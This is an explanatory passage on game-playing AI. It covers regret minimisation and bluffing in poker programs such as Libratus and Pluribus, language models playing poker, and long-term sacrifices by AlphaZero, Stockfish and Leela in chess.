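Nobody can solve full-size poker by writing out equations like these. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds an approximate equilibrium by playing a game against itself many times. The *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took. The algorithm keeps a running total of regret for each action at each *information set*, which is everything the player to move can see. Kuhn's game has twelve information sets, one for each cell in the table of strategies above.

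1. At the start, every action at an information set has the same probability.
2. The algorithm goes through the whole game and calculates what each action would earn if both players followed their current strategies afterwards. It weights each result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead there, as if the player were trying to get there. This is why the values are called *counterfactual*.
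3. For each action, it subtracts the average value of the current strategy and adds the difference to the running total.
4. It sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, a rule called *regret matching*. If no total is positive, the probabilities are equal again.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps an average of all the strategies it has used.

*Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) writes the running total for action a at information set I as

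R^T(I, a) = Σ_t [v^t(I, a) − v^t(I)]

where v^t(I, a) is the value of the action on iteration t and v^t(I) is the value of the current strategy.

An example is the first player's opening decision with the jack in Kuhn's game. The weights in step 2 are the same for both actions, so this calculation omits them. On the first iteration, both players choose each action half the time. A bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A check averages −1.25, partly because the player still calls a bet with the jack half the time. The current strategy averages −0.875, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. Only betting has positive total regret, so the player always bets the jack on the second iteration.

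By then the opponent's strategy has changed, and they call with every queen and king. Betting the jack now loses two chips, while checking and folding loses one. The player bet, so the new regret is 0 for betting and +1 for checking. The totals are 0.375 for betting and −0.375 + 1 = 0.625 for checking, so the third strategy bluffs with probability 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.625) = 37.5%. The bluffing probability has gone from 50% to 100% to 37.5%. It keeps changing with the opponent's strategy, and its average approaches the equilibrium range of 0 to 1/3.

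*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) sets out the theorem that a player's total regret is never more than the sum of the positive regret totals at the separate information sets, so the algorithm can update each information set separately. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from the average strategies. The proof assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) includes a game where CFR can fail without that condition.

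In 2015, a faster version called CFR+ essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has just under 10^14 decision points. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so an action can recover quickly after a bad start. According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024), a perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy by only 0.986 big blinds per thousand hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

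The resulting strategy includes bluffs and traps, but the algorithm has no rule for either. It stores one number for betting the jack and another for checking it, and raises the probability of whichever would have earned more. It doesn't represent the opponent's beliefs or any intention to change them. Betting the jack earns more when opponents fold the queen more often, and the algorithm accounts for their reaction only through that frequency.

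CFR also credits a check on the first round for chips won on the last, without the credit-assignment problem that AlphaGo's training faced. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the hand and adds up the chips, without discounting later results or estimating values along the way. This requires going through the whole game, which is impossible for no-limit hold'em, the game that the programs Libratus and Pluribus later played.

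### Bluffs in recent small-game studies

Small games remain useful for checking what learning methods do. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) discusses Kuhn's game with three players and a fourth card, an ace. The game's known equilibria include bets with a jack or queen and checks with a king or ace, so bluffing and slow-playing both still occur with three players.

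*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compares CFR with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action so that the program can choose the action with the highest estimate. The programs played a two-round game with one private card per player and one shared card, using a 52-card deck instead of the usual six cards. They trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000. A raise with an unpaired card below ten counted as a bluff, and the bluff succeeded if the opponent folded immediately. CFR bluffed more often, but the success rates were close, at 36% for CFR and 34% for DQN. A stricter statistical test gave 37% and 39%.

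Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffed more because it has to stay unpredictable, while DQN bluffs only when bluffing looks profitable. But CFR has no separate goal of being unpredictable. Like DQN, it shifts towards actions that would have earned more. The version in this study also trained against DQN instead of against itself, and had not converged to an equilibrium. The bluffing rates are therefore better evidence about these two programs than about the two methods. The similar success rates also don't show that the bluffs were equally good. A pot-sized bluff that always loses when called has to succeed half the time to break even. To break even at the rates in this study, a player would need smaller bets, some wins after a call, or folds on a later round, which the study did not count as successes.

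They formally define a bluff as an action that suggests a stronger hand than the player holds and earns more than checking or calling would. Betting the jack in Kuhn's game doesn't meet the second condition, because in equilibrium betting and checking both lose exactly one chip on average. Their definition would therefore exclude the standard example of a correct bluff.

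## Libratus and Pluribus, 2017 to 2019: traps and bluffs over several betting rounds

Texas hold'em has four rounds of betting, one before any of the five shared cards appear and one each after the third, fourth and fifth. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. This gives the two-player game about 10^161 decision points, far too many for counterfactual regret minimisation to go through.

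Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University got round this by solving a smaller game in advance and working out the details during play. Their program Libratus beat four top professionals at the two-player game in January 2017. Pluribus, which they built with Facebook AI, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

### The three parts of Libratus

The first part of Libratus was a *blueprint*, a complete strategy for a simplified game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) allowed only certain bet sizes, so that a bet of $101 might count as $100. They also treated similar hands as identical on the last two rounds, which reduced the 2.4 billion possible hands on the last round to 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm give the simplified game's size in *Libratus* as about 10^12 decision points. They solved it with a version of regret minimisation that samples hands instead of going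 through the whole game each time. They used no neural network to compute the blueprint, although Dharna and colleagues call Libratus neural-network-based.

From the third betting round on, the second part of Libratus replaced the blueprint with a more detailed strategy, worked out for the hand in progress without grouping cards. A chess program can solve an endgame without knowing how the players reached it, but a poker program can't, because the right play in one situation depends on what both players would have done in others.

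Libratus handled this by solving a modified game in which the opponent can take a payment instead of playing on. Suppose the blueprint estimates that an opponent with a pair of nines can expect to win $300 from this point. In the modified game, that opponent can either take $300 immediately or play on against the new strategy. Every other hand has its own payment. Libratus looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than taking the payment, whatever the opponent holds. If the new strategy bluffed too rarely, an opponent with nines could safely fold to big bets, and playing on might be worth more than $300. The payments therefore stop the program from dropping bluffs that the rest of its strategy relies on.

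Whenever the opponent bet an amount that was not in the simplified game, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact amount included. In a small test game, this cut what a perfect opponent could win from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). For comparison, a player who folds every hand of the two-player game loses 750 mbb. Libratus left out the exits the first time it re-solved on the third round, because re-solving without them often works well and needs less preparation. But in one of three other test games, re-solving without exits made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as not re-solving at all.

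On the first round, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size in the blueprint, and the professionals could look for sizes where the rounding made it play worse. Each night the third part, the self-improver, picked three sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It calculated a response to each and added to the blueprint those that were accurate enough by morning.

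Re-solving seems to have helped a great deal. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 ± 15 mbb, but with re-solving Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb.

### The 2017 match

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, specialists in two-player poker, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days and shared a $200,000 prize pool. Both sides started every hand with $20,000 in chips, or 200 big blinds, regardless of the previous hand's result.

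Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, or about $1.76 million in chips over the match, and beat each of its four opponents. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent samples. The hands weren't strictly independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin was so large that the conclusion hardly depends on this assumption.

In a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalled that the organisers gave the professionals a log at the end of each day showing every hand Libratus had held. The professionals could check which of its bets had been bluffs, and they still lost, as the theory predicts against an equilibrium strategy. But the logs could reveal only a small part of the strategy, because most situations in the game never came up.

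### How Pluribus handled six players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing on average. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, their strategies may not form an equilibrium together. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players, whether or not its strategy was an equilibrium.

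Pluribus learned its blueprint strategy through self-play, starting from random play and without data from human games. This took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus had used about 25 million core hours, roughly half of them for experiments and evaluation.

With six players, Pluribus could not always search to the end of the hand, so it sometimes had to stop early and estimate the value of the remaining play. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this is difficult in a game with hidden information. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and evaluates each choice against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Every choice has an expected value of 0, so the program may end up always playing rock. A real opponent could then win every time by playing paper.

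Pluribus avoided this by letting every player still in the hand, including itself, choose among four ways of playing on from the point where the search stopped. These were the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folded more often, one that called more often and one that raised more often. If Pluribus bluffed too much in the search, its opponents could switch to the version that called more, and if it bluffed too little, they could switch to the one that folded more.

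Before acting, Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and only then looked up the action for its actual cards. The same calculation therefore covered checking with a strong hand and checking with a weak one.

### The Pluribus experiments

In the first experiment, 13 professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing five at a time against one copy of Pluribus. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. All players started every hand with 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. For example, AIVAT subtracts part of the winnings when Pluribus is dealt good cards.

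Facebook AI (2019) reports a later session with Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best player in the world at this format.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies against Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

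The first result's p-value of 0.028 comes from a test of only whether Pluribus was ahead. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The combined result against Elias and Ferguson, a win rate of 32 mbb with a p-value of 0.014, strengthens the overall case. Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, but its lead over Loeliger was too small to distinguish from an even match.

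Even after the correction for luck, a few hands could move the average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) mention in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the professionals in the first experiment played 13 more hands than planned. Including those extra hands would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb, so Pluribus must have won about 33 big blinds in them.

### The lines that surprised professionals

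The most famous plays were Libratus's *overbets*, bets larger than the pot. In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Les remembered bets of 250% and 500% of the pot, according to GeekWire. Brown later described bets of around $10,000 into pots of $100 or $200, well above the range he gave in 2017.

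The last-round rule for bluffing explains how such bets can pay. Suppose the pot is 100, the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser, and both sides play the equilibrium:

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls | Average extra winnings with the winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 50 |
| 500 | 45% | 17% | 83 |
| 2,000 | 49% | 5% | 95 |

With a bet of 20 times the pot, the opponent folds about 19 times in 20, but the rare calls are so large that the bet adds nearly twice as much to a winning hand's average winnings as a pot-sized bet would. The bettor also needs almost as many bluffs as strong hands. In a real hand, the bettor is rarely certain of winning, and a huge bet is much riskier when the opponent might have something better. Brown said that top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players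 who went all in for no reason. He said the bets became much more popular at high stakes after the match.

Pluribus often made *donk bets*, opening the betting on one round after calling on the previous one. Players in that position traditionally check and wait for the previous round's raiser to bet again. Brown and Sandholm write that Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do, but the paper gives no frequencies. Pluribus also tried *limping*, which means calling the big blind on the first round instead of raising. It gradually gave this up during self-play, except in the small blind, where a player has already put in half the big blind. Neither habit takes much patience. A donk bet gives up the chance to let the raiser bet first, and limping lets a player stay in the hand for the fewest chips.

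The evidence for slow-playing is weaker than the evidence for overbets. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) includes one clip captioned as Pluribus setting a trap and another as a "massive bluff". Pluribus won both hands, but the university presumably picked them because they were impressive, so we can't tell from them how often its traps worked. Sandholm and Brown said that Libratus seemed more passive than people in some spots and far more aggressive in others, but a passive player may be checking mediocre hands as well as strong ones. The theory gives good reason to expect both programs to slow-play sometimes, but neither of the main papers measures it.

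Some professionals were more impressed by how consistently Pluribus played. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but mostly can't. Ferguson praised its small profitable bets on the last round with hands only slightly likely to be best. The experiments measured the overall win rate, so they don't show how much of it came from any of these habits.

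### One hand, round by round

*SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) gives an example from a three-player tournament that shows how a small loss on one round can pay off on the next. The same arithmetic applies to Pluribus, though it didn't play this hand. All amounts are in big blinds.

1. A player with the queen and ten of spades raises to 2. One opponent calls, the other folds their blind of 1, and the pot is 5.
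2. The first shared cards are a four, a seven and a six. The opponent bets 1. The player has no pair but calls, and the pot is 7.
3. The next card is an eight. The opponent bets 1 again and the player calls, making the pot 9. A nine would now complete a straight from six to ten.
4. The last card is a nine. The opponent bets 1 and the player raises to 6.5.

The call in step 3 costs 1 for a chance to win 8, the pot plus the opponent's bet. Four of the 46 cards the player can't see are nines. If only a nine wins and no more betting follows, 46 such calls win 8 four times and lose 1 the other 42 times, for an average loss of 0.22. To break even, the player has to win another 2.5 on the last round whenever the nine comes. The opponent's bet on that round supplies 1, and the player's raise wins another 5.5 if the opponent calls it, so the opponent has to call about 27% of the time. A queen or a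 ten might also win the pot, in which case the player can break even with smaller winnings on the last round.

The example stops at the raise. Over the whole hand, the player wins 6 if the opponent folds and 11.5 if the opponent calls and loses.

### How long poker programs wait

Libratus and Pluribus could wait at most four betting rounds for a return. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* describes a two-player match as a series of separate games, with a fixed limit on how much a player can win or lose in each. Winnings and losses do not carry over from one game to the next.

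People often plan beyond a single hand. A player might make a hopeless bluff early in the evening and show it, hoping that opponents will call more often later when the player has strong cards. In Pluribus's training, such a bluff would have counted only as lost chips. Pluribus played a fixed strategy that took no account of its opponents' tendencies, and it never gave up chips to influence what they would expect in later hands. Its opponents could still form an impression of it, because they knew which player it was, and in the first experiment they kept the same aliases throughout so that everyone could track everyone else's habits.

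In a tournament, unlike in the games Libratus and Pluribus played, chips carry over from one hand to the next. Maugin and Cazenave point out that doubling a player's chips doesn't double their chance of winning the tournament, so it can be right to turn down a bet that would gain chips on average. A program trained for the result of a whole tournament would have a reason, which Libratus and Pluribus lacked, to give up chips in one hand for the sake of a later one.

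Libratus's overnight repairs carried improvements from one day to the next. Chou found its ability to "learn every day and get better" the most surprising thing about it, GeekWire reports. But Brown and Sandholm designed a separate module for these repairs, with a fixed procedure for choosing bet sizes. Libratus never lost a hand on purpose to find out how the professionals would bet, and its daytime strategy didn't take the next morning's improvements into account. Sandholm told the Tribune-Review that Libratus looked for holes in its own play, and most of the repairs would have worked against anyone, so the module was not mainly a way to exploit these opponents. One type of repair came closer to exploitation because it assumed that the opponent would use a particular bet size. Libratus used it only when the opponent bet that size most of the time.

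### Poker programs and language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still measure new programs against ones that approximate equilibrium play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes GTO Wizard as the strongest current benchmark for the two-player no-limit game. GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 194 ± 41 mbb over 150,000 hands.

Language models can explain poker theory well but have played much worse than these programs. With ordinary prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 lost to GTO Wizard by 204 ± 44 mbb and GPT-5.5 lost by 132 ± 25. Some mistakes were very basic. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more among the shared cards, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air".

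Maugin and Cazenave built SpinGPT by further training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional. At first it lost heavily to Slumbot because it kept going all in. That was often right in the short tournaments it had learned from, where players start with 25 big blinds, but disastrous with 200. After Maugin and Cazenave replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones, it won by 134 ± 129 mbb over 30,000 hands, so its true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. A second round of training, on hands from an equilibrium solver, produced a version that beat the first by 132 ± 72 mbb with 25 big blinds each.

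Li and colleagues left the models unchanged and gave them advice during play. Their program PokerSkill identifies the situation, including the type of hand and the betting so far, and retrieves guidance for it from a library that experienced players wrote. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard fell to 57 ± 21 mbb and Claude Opus 4.6's to 80 ± 29 mbb. Both lost less to GTO Wizard than Slumbot had, though neither played Slumbot directly.

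Li and colleagues emphasise that PokerSkill needs no training and no solver during play. But the experts who wrote the library had studied equilibrium play for years, so they passed on to the models some of what solvers had found. The experts also supplied much of the planning across rounds. PokerSkill keeps a running total of the betting pressure on each player and uses it to limit the model's actions. The improvement is therefore good evidence that language models can use detailed poker advice, but much weaker evidence that they can plan a trap over several rounds on their own.

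## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, 2017 to 2026: material given up for lasting advantage

A poker hand lasts at most four betting rounds, but a chess player can give up a pawn on move 8 and still be behind on move 50. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, won a game that way in 2017. DeepMind trained separate copies of it for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each was given only the rules, started from random play and became superhuman.

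### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network, like AlphaGo Zero's, gives a prior probability for each legal move and a value for the position. In chess, that value has to allow for draws.

The search also works as before. In each position of its tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and u is the bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. AlphaGo multiplied this bonus by a constant c, but in AlphaZero c grows with N, the number of visits to the current position:

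c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

It starts at about 1.25 and reaches 5.2 after a million visits, so a long search keeps trying unlikely moves.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, had access to AlphaZero's unpublished games and evaluations. Their book *Game Changer* (2019) shows the early stages of AlphaZero's search in a game where it was two pawns down. The table gives three of the moves AlphaZero considered, with Q on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the formula's result, assuming the percentages mean 13, 7 and 5 visits out of 67.

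| Move | Prior | Share of visits | Q | Q plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 30% | 19% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Pawn to c6 | 16% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Pawn to d5 | 10% | 7% | 0.87 | 1.05 |

The bishop move had the highest prior probability and the most visits so far, but the next simulation would explore the pawn move to d5, which AlphaZero eventually played.

AlphaZero was trained with the same loss function as AlphaGo Zero, with the search's visit counts and the final result as targets. The chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 800 simulations for each move. At first the play was almost random and nearly every game was a draw, so the network learned mainly from the few games that one side happened to win. No reward depended on material and there was no discount for delay, so losing a pawn on move 8 affected the reward only if it changed the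 result.

### The matches with Stockfish

DeepMind's opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up hand-written features such as material, king safety and the mobility of the pieces, each with its own weight. Its *alpha-beta search* examined tens of millions of positions a second and skipped lines that could not affect the choice of move.

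*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a first match of 100 games against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Many chess programmers and players objected to the conditions. *AlphaZero Chess* (Doggers) quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He objected that both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, although its developers had put a lot of work into making it do so. He added that Stockfish was a year-old version, with more search threads than anyone had tested properly and too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had far more powerful hardware.

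DeepMind ran a larger match for *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games, with three hours for each side and an extra 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC final. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57%. It also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book.

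The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, but AlphaZero was still clearly ahead. The two programs' hardware was hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish could not use. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. chess24 pointed out that the newly released Stockfish 10 might have done better.

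### Combinations and positional sacrifices

Chess players call a forcing sequence of moves a *combination*. If a combination begins with a sacrifice, the player can calculate the return, which may be checkmate or more material than was given up. Deep Blue's pawn offer to Kasparov in 1996 was a sacrifice of this kind.

In a *positional sacrifice*, a player gives up material for a lasting advantage, such as an enemy king with nowhere to go, but can't list the moves that will turn it into a win. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) also distinguish sacrifices made for concrete tactical reasons from those made for a long-term improvement in the position.

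Whether a sacrifice is positional or a combination depends on how far ahead the player can calculate. Giving up a pawn and regaining it after 12 plies is a positional sacrifice for a program that looks five plies ahead, like those of 1974, and a combination for Deep Blue. The moves alone therefore can't show that a program accepted an uncertain return, because it may have searched further ahead than the people watching.

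### A game from the 2017 match

Sadler and Regan call one of AlphaZero's wins "Risky rooks". Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, gives all 60 moves. AlphaZero played White.

On move 8, Stockfish's knight took a pawn in the centre. Stockfish then used several moves to bring the knight back and reroute it via the edge of the board. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but it was not the first to sacrifice this pawn. People had played the opening before, and Keene marks Black's 15th move as the first new one.

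AlphaZero used the time to restrict Black's pieces. By move 29 it had rooks on d6 and f6, deep in Black's half of the board, leaving Black's pieces few useful moves. It then pushed its *h-pawn*, the pawn on the right-hand edge of the board, from h3 to h6 between moves 31 and 42. On h6 the pawn guarded g7, a square next to the black king, so the king could no longer move there.

On move 44 Stockfish took a second pawn with its queen. A rook attacked the queen, which retreated to the corner. The retreat looks like a blunder. Stockfish chose it under a one-minute limit, but Sadler and Regan report that Sadler's engines chose the same move after six hours or more.

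On move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which players call *sacrificing the exchange*. The same knight had taken the pawn on move 8, and Keene calls it Black's only useful active piece. By move 50 the black king had no legal move. Black's queen had two, one to a square where White's h-pawn could take it and one capturing a rook that White's queen protected.

Stockfish could still move its other rook and its pawns, but it had no way to free the queen. AlphaZero advanced another pawn to protect its own rook, then moved its queen across the board to capture a pawn. On move 56 Stockfish gave up its queen for the rook, and it resigned after move 60. AlphaZero had been behind on material from move 8 to move 57. After it gave up the exchange, it needed ten moves to get ahead.

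The same approach worked in an endgame from 2018 that Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class". AlphaZero, playing Black, let Stockfish take a far-advanced pawn on move 33. Stockfish's knight had to go to the edge of the board to take it, and AlphaZero used the time to advance pawns that shut in the white king and bishop. AlphaZero won a pawn back on move 40, gave one up again two moves later and levelled the material on move 50. Stockfish resigned on move 57, with its king still stuck in the corner.

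### What the pieces were worth

Tomašev and colleagues estimated the value of each piece from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second a move. They predicted each game's result from piece counts alone:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' counts of one type of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens). The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. After fitting the weights, Tomašev and colleagues divided each one by the pawn's weight.

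| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AlphaZero's games | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Usual values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Giving up a rook for a knight therefore costs 5.63 − 3.05 = 2.58 pawns, compared with 2 on the usual scale. These values give the following balance in "Risky rooks":

| Point in the game | White's material balance, in pawns |
|---|---|
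| Black takes the first pawn (move 8) | −1.00 |
| Black takes the second pawn (move 44) | −1.72 |
| White gives a rook for a knight (move 47) | −4.30 |
| White has won back two pawns (move 56) | −2.30 |
| White has won the queen for a rook (move 57) | +1.57 |

The second figure is −1.72 instead of −2 because White by then had a bishop against Black's knight. AlphaZero's largest material deficit was well over the value of a bishop.

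In *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues write that the program seems to value material less than people do. The piece values neither support nor contradict this, because they are divided by the pawn's weight and so show only what pieces are worth relative to each other. If every piece had mattered half as much to the result, all the weights would have been roughly halved and the table would look the same. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating the values as a gold standard, because the sample of AlphaZero's games doesn't cover the full variety of human play and human games tend to be shorter.

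McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear models to predict chess concepts from the activity of each layer of AlphaZero's network. The models could predict Stockfish 8's material score, but after AlphaZero had trained for about 100,000 steps, their predictions from the later layers became less accurate. This fits the idea that the later layers combine material with other information instead of carrying a fixed count forward. However, the result is only a correlation, and a linear model can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

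### Preferring a position without seeing the win

AlphaZero's value function was trained on finished games, so it can rate a position highly when the opponent's king and queen are trapped, even if the win is 20 moves away. AlphaZero can work out the remaining moves in later searches.

Stockfish 8 could also rate a position with less material more highly. Sadler and Regan print its evaluation of a sample position in which White is 52 units behind on material in the middlegame score but 79 ahead on king safety, and the total is almost level. But Stockfish applied the same weight to a feature in very different positions. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that such weights have to be small, because a large weight would distort the score in positions where the feature mattered little. A neural network can give a feature a large effect in some positions and almost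 none in others.

Suppose a queen in the corner usually escapes in a move or two, so trapping it is worth half a pawn on average. If an enemy pawn on h6 and a rook on f6 keep it there permanently, trapping it may be worth five pawns. An evaluation that adds up separate features, with a single weight for a trapped queen, would need a weight near half a pawn, which is too low to justify a sacrifice of 2.58 pawns. A network that has learned how the three pieces work together can value this trap highly enough to justify the sacrifice.

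AlphaZero's search may add to the effect. Stockfish takes its evaluation from the best line it has found for both sides, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined, giving more weight to those it visited more. Sadler and Regan believe this helps AlphaZero head for positions that are promising in many lines, without having worked out any one of them. Averaging can also hide a single strong reply until the search has visited it often enough, which is probably part of why AlphaGo let Lee Sedol play the wedge.

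Grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said in Doggers that in the first match, Stockfish often rated its position as fine for about 20 moves, and then the position deteriorated very quickly. Stockfish's search didn't look far enough ahead to find the damage, and its evaluation gave too little weight to what would cause it.

### Stockfish and Leela after AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers used its published method to build *Leela Chess Zero*, an open-source engine that appeared in 2018. Leela learned from self-play and uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, although its network can also play strong chess without search. Leela has played Stockfish in several finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

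*Whole-board play!* (Sadler, 2025) analyses a game from the 2025 final in which Stockfish made the long sacrifice and Leela took the material, the reverse of what one might expect in these games. On move 14 Stockfish, playing White, made a pawn move that looked like a beginner's mistake and allowed Leela to take a rook for a bishop on the next move.

Stockfish's evaluation at that point was +1.54, which Sadler calls decisive. It fell to 0.67 by move 19, rose to 2.23 on move 24 and reached 3.40 on move 26. Leela's evaluation was pessimistic throughout. Leela returned the exchange on move 30, and Stockfish won the endgame. The swings in Stockfish's evaluation suggest that it had not calculated the whole win when it gave up the rook, but Sadler thinks it had calculated the last part, in which Leela had to return the exchange.

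By then Stockfish had its own neural network, *NNUE*, which it adopted in 2020. The network is small, takes little computation to update after each move and runs on ordinary processors, so Stockfish could keep its fast alpha-beta search. Stockfish 19 was the latest official release in November 2026, according to Pohl (2026). NNUE helps explain why the contrast in style from 2017 no longer holds, but it can't be the whole explanation. Sadler compares the 2025 game with one from earlier in 2020, when Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation. In that game too, Stockfish gave up a rook for a bishop and got a crushing attack against the weakened king.

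Leela has also played grandmasters at odds, starting the game without a knight or another piece. On AlphaZero's values, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns, more than the material given up in the exchange sacrifice in "Risky rooks". But a handicap isn't a sacrifice, because Leela gets nothing on the board in return. Against an equally strong opponent it should lose, and an evaluation trained on games between equals would rate almost every move as losing. To choose well among those moves, the engine has to allow for a weaker opponent, for example by keeping pieces on the board and complicating the position. A win at odds doesn't show that the knight was worth giving up, because it depends on the engine being much stronger than its opponent. A sound positional sacrifice should work against the best defence.

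### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that people could learn. They compared the line that its search preferred with worse lines from the same search. For each comparison, they looked for the simplest direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two:

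minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

Here z⁺_t is the network's activity t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻_t is its activity at the same step of a worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero. Schut and colleagues then kept only concepts that helped another program learn and that contained information missing from human games.

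In one example from Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero makes a positional sacrifice, giving up time and pressure but no material. White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn on that side and continue the attack, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, yet Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

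Four grandmasters tried positions like this, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Vachier-Lagrave. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, which suggests that some of its long plans follow patterns people can recognise and don't come only from calculating further. But only four players took part, and the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in their own games.

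### How often do these engines sacrifice?

The claim that AlphaZero plays sacrificial chess rests mainly on selected games. Silver and colleagues published 20 games, chosen by the grandmaster Sadler, and write that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage in "several games" among them. A grandmaster looking for the best games will naturally pick spectacular wins, so sacrifices that ended in one of the 839 draws or six losses are much less likely to appear in a book.

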